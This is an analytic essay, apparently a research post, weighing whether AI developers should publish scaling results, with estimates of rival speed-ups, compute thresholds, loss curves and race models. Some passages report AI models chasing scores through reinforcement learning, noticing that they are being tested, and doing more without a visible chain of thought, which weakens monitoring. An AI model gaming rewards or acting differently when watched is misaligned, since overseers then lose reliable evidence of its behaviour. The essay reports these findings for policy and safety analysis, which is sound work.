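*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of compute from the effects of shared progress and each company's own technology. Below the frontier, shared and proprietary methods contribute about equally to efficiency. At the frontier, proprietary methods matter less because performance depends more on scale. This evidence suggests that a company that published its methods would mainly help others build good models cheaply, and would do less to help them overtake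 it.

### An estimate in months

Publication can't speed up a rival by more than the time the rival would have needed to find the result, or an equally good substitute, alone. This gives an upper limit that a developer can estimate. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g each year, a method that saves a factor s is worth

T = 12 × ln(s) / ln(g) months

of ordinary progress. The formula treats the rival as improving at the same rate as the field.

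*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a value for g. The study combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Within families of models trained by the same recipe, capability rose by about 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, better methods raised capability by about 0.297 points a year at constant compute. Efficiency therefore grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

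With g = 6, a twofold saving advances a developer by 12 × 0.693/1.792 = 4.6 months. A threefold saving advances it by 7.4 months and a fourfold saving by 9.3. Publishing something like the Chinchilla rule would therefore advance a rival by at most five to nine months, if the rival had not already found it.

The value of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, mostly because estimates of how much compute helps differ between the model families they used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a slower rate, with the compute needed halving every eight to nine months. The table shows how much difference this makes.

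| Yearly gain in efficiency | Twofold saving | Threefold saving | Fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.8 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 8 to 9 months | 13 to 14 months | 16 to 18 months |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 9.3 months |
| 9 (Ho and colleagues, for the most efficient models) | 3.8 months | 6.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 50 (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 2.1 months | 3.4 months | 4.3 months |

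A rival would usually gain less than the central estimate, because it may already have the result or learn it some other way. Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI, recalls that several people independently discovered chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning, within two months of GPT-3's release. A rival may also hire someone who knows the result, since Bostrom observes that ideas spread when staff and interns move between companies. Cottier suspects that information sometimes leaks between researchers at different companies, and he notes that a journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or something like it, 11 months before the company announced it.

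Developers also rarely publish immediately. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine. At the central rate, a nine-month delay would eliminate the value of a threefold saving.

An example with invented probabilities shows how these reductions combine. A developer finds a threefold saving and publishes it three months later. The rival would have needed 7.4 months from the date of the discovery, so at most 4.4 months remain. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the rival already has the method. If it doesn't, suppose there is an even chance that it would have learned the method from a new employee or a leak two months after the publication date. The expected speed-up is then

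2/3 × (1/2 × 4.4 + 1/2 × 2) = 2.1 months.

This is less than a third of the original 7.4. A developer can replace the probabilities with its own estimates, and it should know better than outsiders how often its researchers leave for competitors.

The gap between the leading companies provides a rough check. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, 0.2 points is a little over four months of progress. A close competitor would therefore probably not have needed much longer than that to match most individual results, though it might have used more compute instead of a better method.

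The estimate is too low if all developers stop publishing. The sixfold yearly gain reflects conditions in which developers learn from each other's papers. Without those papers, each developer would improve more slowly and take longer to rediscover each secret. Suppose half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from shared ideas. Without them, the yearly gain would fall from sixfold to about 2.4-fold, and other developers would need almost 15 months to match a threefold saving. One company that withholds one result therefore delays the others only briefly, but a general policy of secrecy could delay them considerably longer.

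The formula also becomes unreliable for very large savings. At the sixfold rate, the 48-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro that Magic reports would equal 26 months of progress. But Magic's recipe became 505 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, far more than it would have at that rate. Magic had started well behind the open-weight models, so some of this was catching up, which is usually quicker than going first. A determined rival might likewise catch up with Magic in less than 26 months.

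These figures all apply to results that a rival can use to train a better model. OpenAI's loss chart doesn't save rivals any experiments, so it could speed them up only by convincing them or their investors that pretraining is still worthwhile. Cottier's figure of six months is the best available for that kind of effect, but it comes from a time when DeepMind and Google had not fully accepted the value of scale. By 2026 every frontier developer had accepted it, so the chart probably sped them up by much less.

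### Whether silence slows anyone down

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, which is one of his arguments for transparency. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not.

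If a company is already buying all the chips it can get, another encouraging scaling curve won't make it buy more. But publication could still speed up its experiments, because even a company working at full effort can waste half of that effort on ideas that fail, and it could learn which ones from a published recipe. American companies also don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the United States, so a public release might be the quickest way for a competitor without spies to learn something.

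Nuclear physicists also tried withholding results. From 1940, American journals held back papers on fission that might have helped Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi did not publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a misleading result and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. The secrecy probably delayed the German project. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on the Western work, so his letter was not the only warning.

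Bostrom warns in general terms that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. An AI developer is most exposed to this risk when it suddenly stops publishing on one subject. If it never publishes its training methods, rivals can infer very little from a missing paper.

Withholding also achieves less when others publish comparable work. Developers of open-weight models routinely release the figures that closed companies hide. Magic took the token counts for its comparison from technical reports by DeepSeek, Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot, and worked out the model sizes from files that anyone can download. A company deciding whether to release its own ratio of tokens to parameters should first check what rivals can already learn from such reports and files. But this public information only partly substitutes for a frontier company's methods.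 By Magic's figures for code, research papers and mathematical reasoning, the open recipes need between 12 and 127 times as much compute as Magic's own, depending on the model and the kind of text, so a developer with a similar advantage would still have something to protect.

### Secrets that accumulate

Successful secrecy could create a different danger. *A small observation about the AI arms race* describes a world in which the leading companies neither publish nor leak their discoveries, so each knows things the others don't. If they decide to cooperate when very powerful AI seems close, they could combine their methods and train a much more capable model than any of them could have trained alone. This is an algorithmic overhang, and the jump in capability would come at about the worst possible time.

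Suppose three companies have each found a different method that cuts compute by a factor of three. If the savings multiply, a company that learns the other two methods gains another factor of nine, equal to almost 15 months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate. In practice, improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes that should have cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but together the changes cut it by a factor of only 7.9. With the same degree of overlap, a company that learned the other two methods at once would still gain about another factor of three, equal to seven or eight months of progress.

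A merger could have the same effect, and so could a government taking over several companies or a thief stealing from all of them. A single company can also build up an overhang of unused research by itself. On one reading of its loss curve, OpenAI applied two years of unused pretraining research at once in early 2026.

Secrecy has a real drawback, since progress could jump if companies later pooled their secrets, but that doesn't mean developers should publish their methods. Publication would avoid the later jump by giving everyone the same gains earlier. Whether that is better depends on how likely the companies are to pool their secrets and how well the world would use the time before they did. If they never pool them, secrecy leaves each company somewhat slower. As a more modest precaution, each developer could tell an overseer how large its unpublished gains are, so that the overseer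 could anticipate the jump without the developers sharing their methods.

### Whether acceleration is a net harm

All of this assumes that speeding up AI development is bad, which Christiano questions. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote in 2023 at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR, he argues that publishing what models and agents can do reduces risk even if it attracts investment. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

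Part of his argument is that published evaluations mostly inform policymakers and others outside the field, because people who build language models already have a good sense of what these models can do. The most eager developers are also short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would do little to speed them up. Government policy, by contrast, seems to depend heavily on whether people agree about what AI can do.

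The rest of his reasoning is about timing. Investment today uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later, when more money was available. Christiano guesses that speeding up progress by one day now, by improving agents, would give back half a day later. He also guesses that a day for technical safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems themselves. The net value of losing a day now, measured in present days, is then

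−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

On these guesses, the acceleration is neither good nor bad. Christiano accepts that the amount given back could reasonably be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. If a later day is still worth two present ones, the result ranges from a loss of one present day to a gain of 0.8. He notes that some people instead believe faster progress now builds momentum and speeds up later progress, in which case the loss would be more than one day.

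Christiano's argument applies well to statements about what a model with a given loss can do, which are more informative to policymakers than to rivals, but poorly to training recipes, which mainly inform rivals. He himself thinks the overhang argument is stronger for agents than for the efficiency of the underlying models. His argument has also weakened with time. If days become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, a day lost in 2026 matters more than one lost in 2023, and there may be less time left to recover half of it.

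## What outsiders miss when results are withheld

The harm from withholding a scaling result is harder to express in months than the harm from publishing it. Withholding a result harms outsiders only if seeing it would have changed what they did. The harm therefore depends on what outsiders have to decide, how far ahead they must decide, and which figure would change their minds.

### Decisions that depend on scaling results

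Forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. Governments and companies plan around the dates forecasters give them, and these dates will be wrong if the pace of progress has changed without outsiders noticing. The most useful result for forecasting is a record of model loss by date, and the training compute behind each loss would help forecasters judge whether the pace can last.

Regulators have to decide well in advance. A legislature may take a year to pass a law, and developers then need time to comply, so a compute threshold written today has to suit models that don't exist yet. Figures on algorithmic efficiency would help lawmakers set that threshold, and even knowing the training compute of models already on sale would let them check whether the present one works.

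Safety researchers need time to build tests and monitoring before anyone, including the company's own staff, relies on a new model. For example, many monitoring systems read a model's chain of thought. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post about loss, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A researcher who knew that loss was about to fall sharply would have good reason to work on monitoring that doesn't rely on the chain of thought.

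Whether a model improved through pretraining or reinforcement learning also matters to safety researchers. Anthropic audited four recent Claude models that had gone through later training together, and those with stronger base models misbehaved less. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. But he thinks careless reinforcement learning is the greater danger, since a mistake in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. If he is right, safety researchers should worry more about a jump in capability when pretraining loss has hardly moved.

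Daniel Kokotajlo argues more broadly that training very advanced AI in secret is unsafe whatever the company's intentions. If only the company's staff know what its newest system can do, only the few who work on alignment can look for signs that the system's goals have gone wrong. They will be short of time and, having chosen to work at the company, may share its optimism. Outside scientists, who would catch some of their mistakes, won't know there is anything to check. Kokotajlo also fears that secrecy would let a handful of executives and officials acquire enormous power before anyone else could object.

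Publishing a loss value would alert outside scientists that a much stronger model exists, but they couldn't find a flaw in the model's goals without test results or access to the model itself. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports disclosing capabilities and safety evidence more strongly than it supports disclosing scaling curves.

### Thirteen values from OpenAI

When OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models in November 2026, outsiders could compare what they had believed with what the company had known. The table gives some of the values, of which overfeed.news reported the first two and 机器之心 the others. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

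| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

In the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which leaves out the unreleased model, the loss fell 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.70, which is 0.061 below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in November 2026. OpenAI would close that gap in 2.8 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 in about August 2029, or in 0.39 years at the new rate of 0.156, reaching it in April 2027. If the forecaster also knows about the unreleased model, the remaining gap is only 0.032, which brings the date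 forward to early February 2027.

The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is probably this wide because the decline in the table is uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. A single line through these points averages a steep drop and a long flat stretch, so its slope depends heavily on how much weight the first point gets.

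A more serious objection to this test is that no forecaster had been extending the old loss trend, because nobody outside OpenAI had the data points to draw it. Forecasters had been using public capability scores, which show no break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR checked both the Epoch index and one of its own. Someone who relied on these scores would have missed the change in pretraining without being obviously wrong about how capable the models were.

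In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length before they answer. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have relied on this skill and on better pretraining in different proportions at different times. If so, longer reasoning may have driven most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining may have taken over in 2026, with little change in the overall pace.

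On this account, OpenAI's disclosure revealed a change in where progress comes from, and forecasters who care only about capability lost little by not knowing about it. They would lose much more if both kinds of progress became fast at the same time, because they would miss advance warning that public scores were about to rise more steeply.

### Explanations for the bend

The bend in OpenAI's curve could be the start of a lasting acceleration driven by AI-assisted research, or the burst of catching up that gw describes. gw treats the burst as the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had spoken of Spud in these terms. gw suggests that by then OpenAI also had spare computing power, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The largest training runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, which fits the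 five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this was public before OpenAI released any losses, so an attentive outsider could have expected a jump in 2026, though probably not its size. If gw is right, the rate should fall once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

Ord worries that the bend is partly an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the curve may exaggerate how much the models improved at predicting text in general. Ivanov examined this by measuring the losses of 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. All the text was written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the relationship between loss and capability was about the same for each. This makes Ord's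 concern less likely to matter, but an experiment on open models can't rule out a peculiarity of OpenAI's small private sample.

The chart also exaggerates the bend if it doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer before GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose it needs 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.904 × 0.97 = 0.877 per old token. The improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006, and the curve before 2026 would look less flat. The steep part of the curve would hardly change, because all the models on it came after the switch.

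Anthropic's curve provides an independent check. By 机器之心's figures, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. That is about 0.020 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the second, so Anthropic's rate roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. Techkoll reports that METR reads the results similarly and attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

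A flaw in OpenAI's test set can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic. But if AI-assisted research had produced the whole sevenfold change at OpenAI, Anthropic should have seen more than a doubling, since its researchers have equally strong models. The most likely explanation is a moderate acceleration at both companies, plus a good deal of catching up at OpenAI. The second period at Anthropic covers only seven months and a few models, so this could easily change.

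Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help. The training compute of each model would probably help most. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.05. At that rate, lowering the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 without better methods would take (0.902/0.761)^20, or about 30, times as much compute. The exponent comes from other text and much older models, so 30 is a rough figure. But if OpenAI's compute grew that much, the fall in loss is roughly what an old scaling law would predict. If it grew only threefold, OpenAI has found much better methods. Losses for the same 13 models on ordinary prose would also help to settle Ord's question. OpenAI could supply either set of data without describing how it trains its models.

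### What happens to a compute threshold

According to Faisal, Kaplan also wrote in the post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had long overestimated the compute behind the biggest models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

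Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the first training run of its Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov now thinks that several Opus models were probably below 10^26, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high. That guess depended on assumptions about Anthropic's profit from running the models, how efficiently it uses its chips and which number format it trains in. Anthropic could have corrected it by publishing the number of operations it used.

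That number matters because two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. As Nesov points out, Kaplan's wording doesn't rule out that the largest Claude models exceed this threshold. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the California law, which would then require it to publish a safety framework. The law also requires a report on each new frontier model, but not on models below the threshold, however capable they are.

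A fixed threshold becomes weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a threshold that starts at T has to fall to

T/g^t

after t years to keep covering models of the same capability. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about 14 months before Kaplan's statement. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate of g = 6, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the signing needed only about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. With the slower estimates of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, it needed 3.0 to 3.4 × 10^25.

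机器之心 notes that Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations. If efficiency does improve sixfold a year, this would restore the California law's original reach almost exactly. At the same rate, the lower threshold would be as outdated as the present one is now after about 15 months (12 × ln(10)/ln(6)). Even now, it would not cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong model that Magic estimates at 9.67 × 10^24 operations, about 3% below the threshold.

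Lawmakers could instead write a threshold that falls automatically, but they would have to choose g, which outsiders can estimate only very roughly. Developers have much better evidence about their own methods, so their unpublished efficiency results are probably what a regulator would gain most from seeing. Kaplan doubts that a threshold per training run can work for long in any case. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, even with no limit on its internal research. It would still need an enormous amount of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a law could count a developer's total compute over a year.

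The same disclosure affects plans for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to share algorithmic advances openly while inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. How large that is depends on how many operations a run needs. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. In 100 days one chip would therefore do about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 would need 29,000 chips. A run of 10^25 would need only 2,900, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to be dangerous.

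Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Copying it would still take 10^26 operations, and a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more. Inspectors would then have some time left, but less than the earlier public estimates implied. The companies to be inspected under Plan A knew this before the people designing the inspections did.

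### Predicting capabilities from loss

A regulator who no longer trusts compute as a measure might use loss instead, since loss falls whether a developer uses better methods or more chips. But loss barely reflects gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3. The 22-point gap between those two models' capability scores equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch index, assuming that Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed o3.

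Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum.

Ivanov's estimate that loss misses about half of the progress comes from a formula that predicts an open-weight model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a complete freeze on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because developers would move their effort to reinforcement learning.

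Developers could also make their losses look worse on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. A real developer could do something subtler, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that this costs almost nothing because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, whereas a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie.

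Predicting one particular capability is harder still. Suppose three successive models give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%, 35% and 40%. The loss on that answer falls smoothly, from 1.20 to 1.05 to 0.92. But if the first two models give some wrong answer 45% and the third gives it only 25%, the score is zero for the first two models and one for the third. To predict that jump, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, and the pretraining loss doesn't contain this information.

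Long tasks produce another kind of jump, in which a small, steady improvement in the model can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and has a 97% chance of succeeding at each, it finishes about 5% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Pretraining loss averages over every kind of token, so an outsider can't tell from it how reliable the model has become at the steps of any one task.

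OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But it also reported a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse and worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The programming result shows that a developer with many small runs can sometimes forecast a capability, so it may be worth asking developers for such forecasts in addition to the loss.

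Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.76 to important mathematical results only after the results had appeared. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. A regulator who takes the prediction about a loss of 0.70 seriously has an approximate date but doesn't know whether to prepare for better cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or automated AI research.

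### What released models can tell outsiders

Anyone can test a released model, and for many purposes this is better than a scaling result because it measures what the model can do. Public scores alone can even show when a single company's progress changes pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments on LessWrong, separates the Epoch index by developer and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

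Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects it is the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If agents had sped up the whole field a second time, the overall frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. A chart of Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning by date might settle the argument. Outsiders have only fragments of such evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

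The test outsiders choose can determine whether they see an acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI looked at four public measures and found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models in all but one. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task.

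METR's time horizon, the best-known public measure of AI progress, is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates it from 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. Anyone who projected the trend from the period when models were making the first of these gains would overestimate how fast horizons would grow later.

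Forecasts from public data can also be far too high. Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from public benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the public estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Internal work is messier than a benchmark, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. But outsiders without a company's own measurements would overestimate its progress in this case, and publishing those measurements should have made them calmer.

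The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on METR's evaluations of public models. A developer can keep measuring loss after its models have solved nearly every problem in a benchmark, which is one reason Pachocki favours loss as a measure.

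Outsiders can test only the models a company releases. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost equal to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December. In September it had an internal model with a capability score of 181.8, above Fable 5.2's 179.4, and by November another had reached 186.3. That last score is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2's, or about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Until Kaplan's post, the public record of Anthropic's abilities stopped at Fable 5.2, while the company's staff were working with the stronger model.

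## Weighing the two harms

To weigh publication against secrecy, a developer has to express both harms in the same unit, and months work reasonably well. A rival's gain shortens the leader's time for safety work, and an earlier warning gives outsiders more time to prepare, provided they use it. For any audience, then:

net gain = (chance that the audience acts on the result × months of useful warning) − (chance that the result reaches a rival × months the rival gains)

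A developer should weigh the two harms separately for each audience, because a result that is too dangerous to publish may still be worth showing to a smaller group. A published result is certain to reach rivals, but if the developer shows it only to one evaluator bound by an agreement, the chance that it reaches rivals depends on the evaluator's security.

The formula simplifies by giving a month of warning and a month of lead equal value. It also leaves out the possibility that rivals become more or less careful once they learn from a published result how strong the developer is.

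### Races between rivals who know where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI then causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

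Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival will choose a safety of 0.75, so if it wins there is a 25% chance of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.2, it has to lower its safety to 0.3 to avoid losing, because the rival could score 1.2 by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster then rises to 70%. If it had learned instead that the rival's capability was only 0.4, it could have taken every precaution and still won.

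Information can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the teams turn out to be. The table shows averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
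| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but AI developers can't return to it because they make scaling measurements to learn their own capability. Their realistic choice is between the last two columns. Openness adds nine percentage points of risk in the first row and removes 14 in the third, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more relative to capability. With five hostile teams, openness makes almost no difference because the race is already so dangerous.

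Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object that the better team doesn't always win. In their version, two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance matters. If the states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The larger m is, the more a lead matters relative to luck. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so even close rivals remain fairly careful. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher.

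Public knowledge also prevents needless panic. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had four. But learning that a rival is close can start a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government again prioritised its neglected satellite programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months.

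Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. A scaling law makes progress more predictable, so it may itself push AI towards the dangerous end of this range, which would be a further harm of publishing an allocation rule. OpenAI's loss chart mostly gives information about position, and a common test would make that information exact enough to show the companies how close they are. But they already know roughly where they stand from public benchmarks, so the additional danger is probably small.

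Neither model includes the most obvious harm of publishing a method, that it makes the rival more capable. In the earlier example, if a recipe raised the weaker team's capability from 1.2 to 1.4, the leader's safety would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also suggests that catching up can be dangerous. In that model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing can help if the leader chooses carefully what to share. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology in return for other discoveries, but when the prize is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the competitors.

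These results depend heavily on the models' assumptions. For example, risk rises in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model if the loser can also cause a disaster, as it could if several companies were deploying powerful AI at once. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. They also note that leading AI companies were regularly publishing capability results while investing in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. They wrote this before competition between the companies became as intense as it is now, so it is weak evidence about 2026. The models are most useful for showing that it matters how close the rivals are, how hostile they are, and whether cutting corners would win the race.

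### When one developer decides for everyone

Several developers often hold the same result, and any of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well. Each developer estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. The result stays secret only if every developer decides against publishing, so whether it is published depends on the most optimistic developer.

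Suppose publication is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think publication beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29% for two developers, 50% for four and 58% for five.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. By the late 1970s, probably four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse.

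One remedy is for each developer to require a larger expected benefit before publishing. If the true value of publishing varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and developers' estimates have errors of the same size, the threshold depends on how many others hold the result. A developer should publish only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 if one other developer has the result, or 1 if three others do. The developers could also compare their reasons, but this is awkward when they disagree about whether to share information at all. They might have to discuss a kind of result in general terms without revealing who has it.

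The calculation probably exaggerates the problem for AI companies because it treats their mistakes as independent. Their researchers read the same papers, argue on the same forums and move between the same employers. If all four developers made exactly the same mistake, the chance of wrongful publication would be 16%, not 50%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy, since people who act against a consensus are sometimes right.

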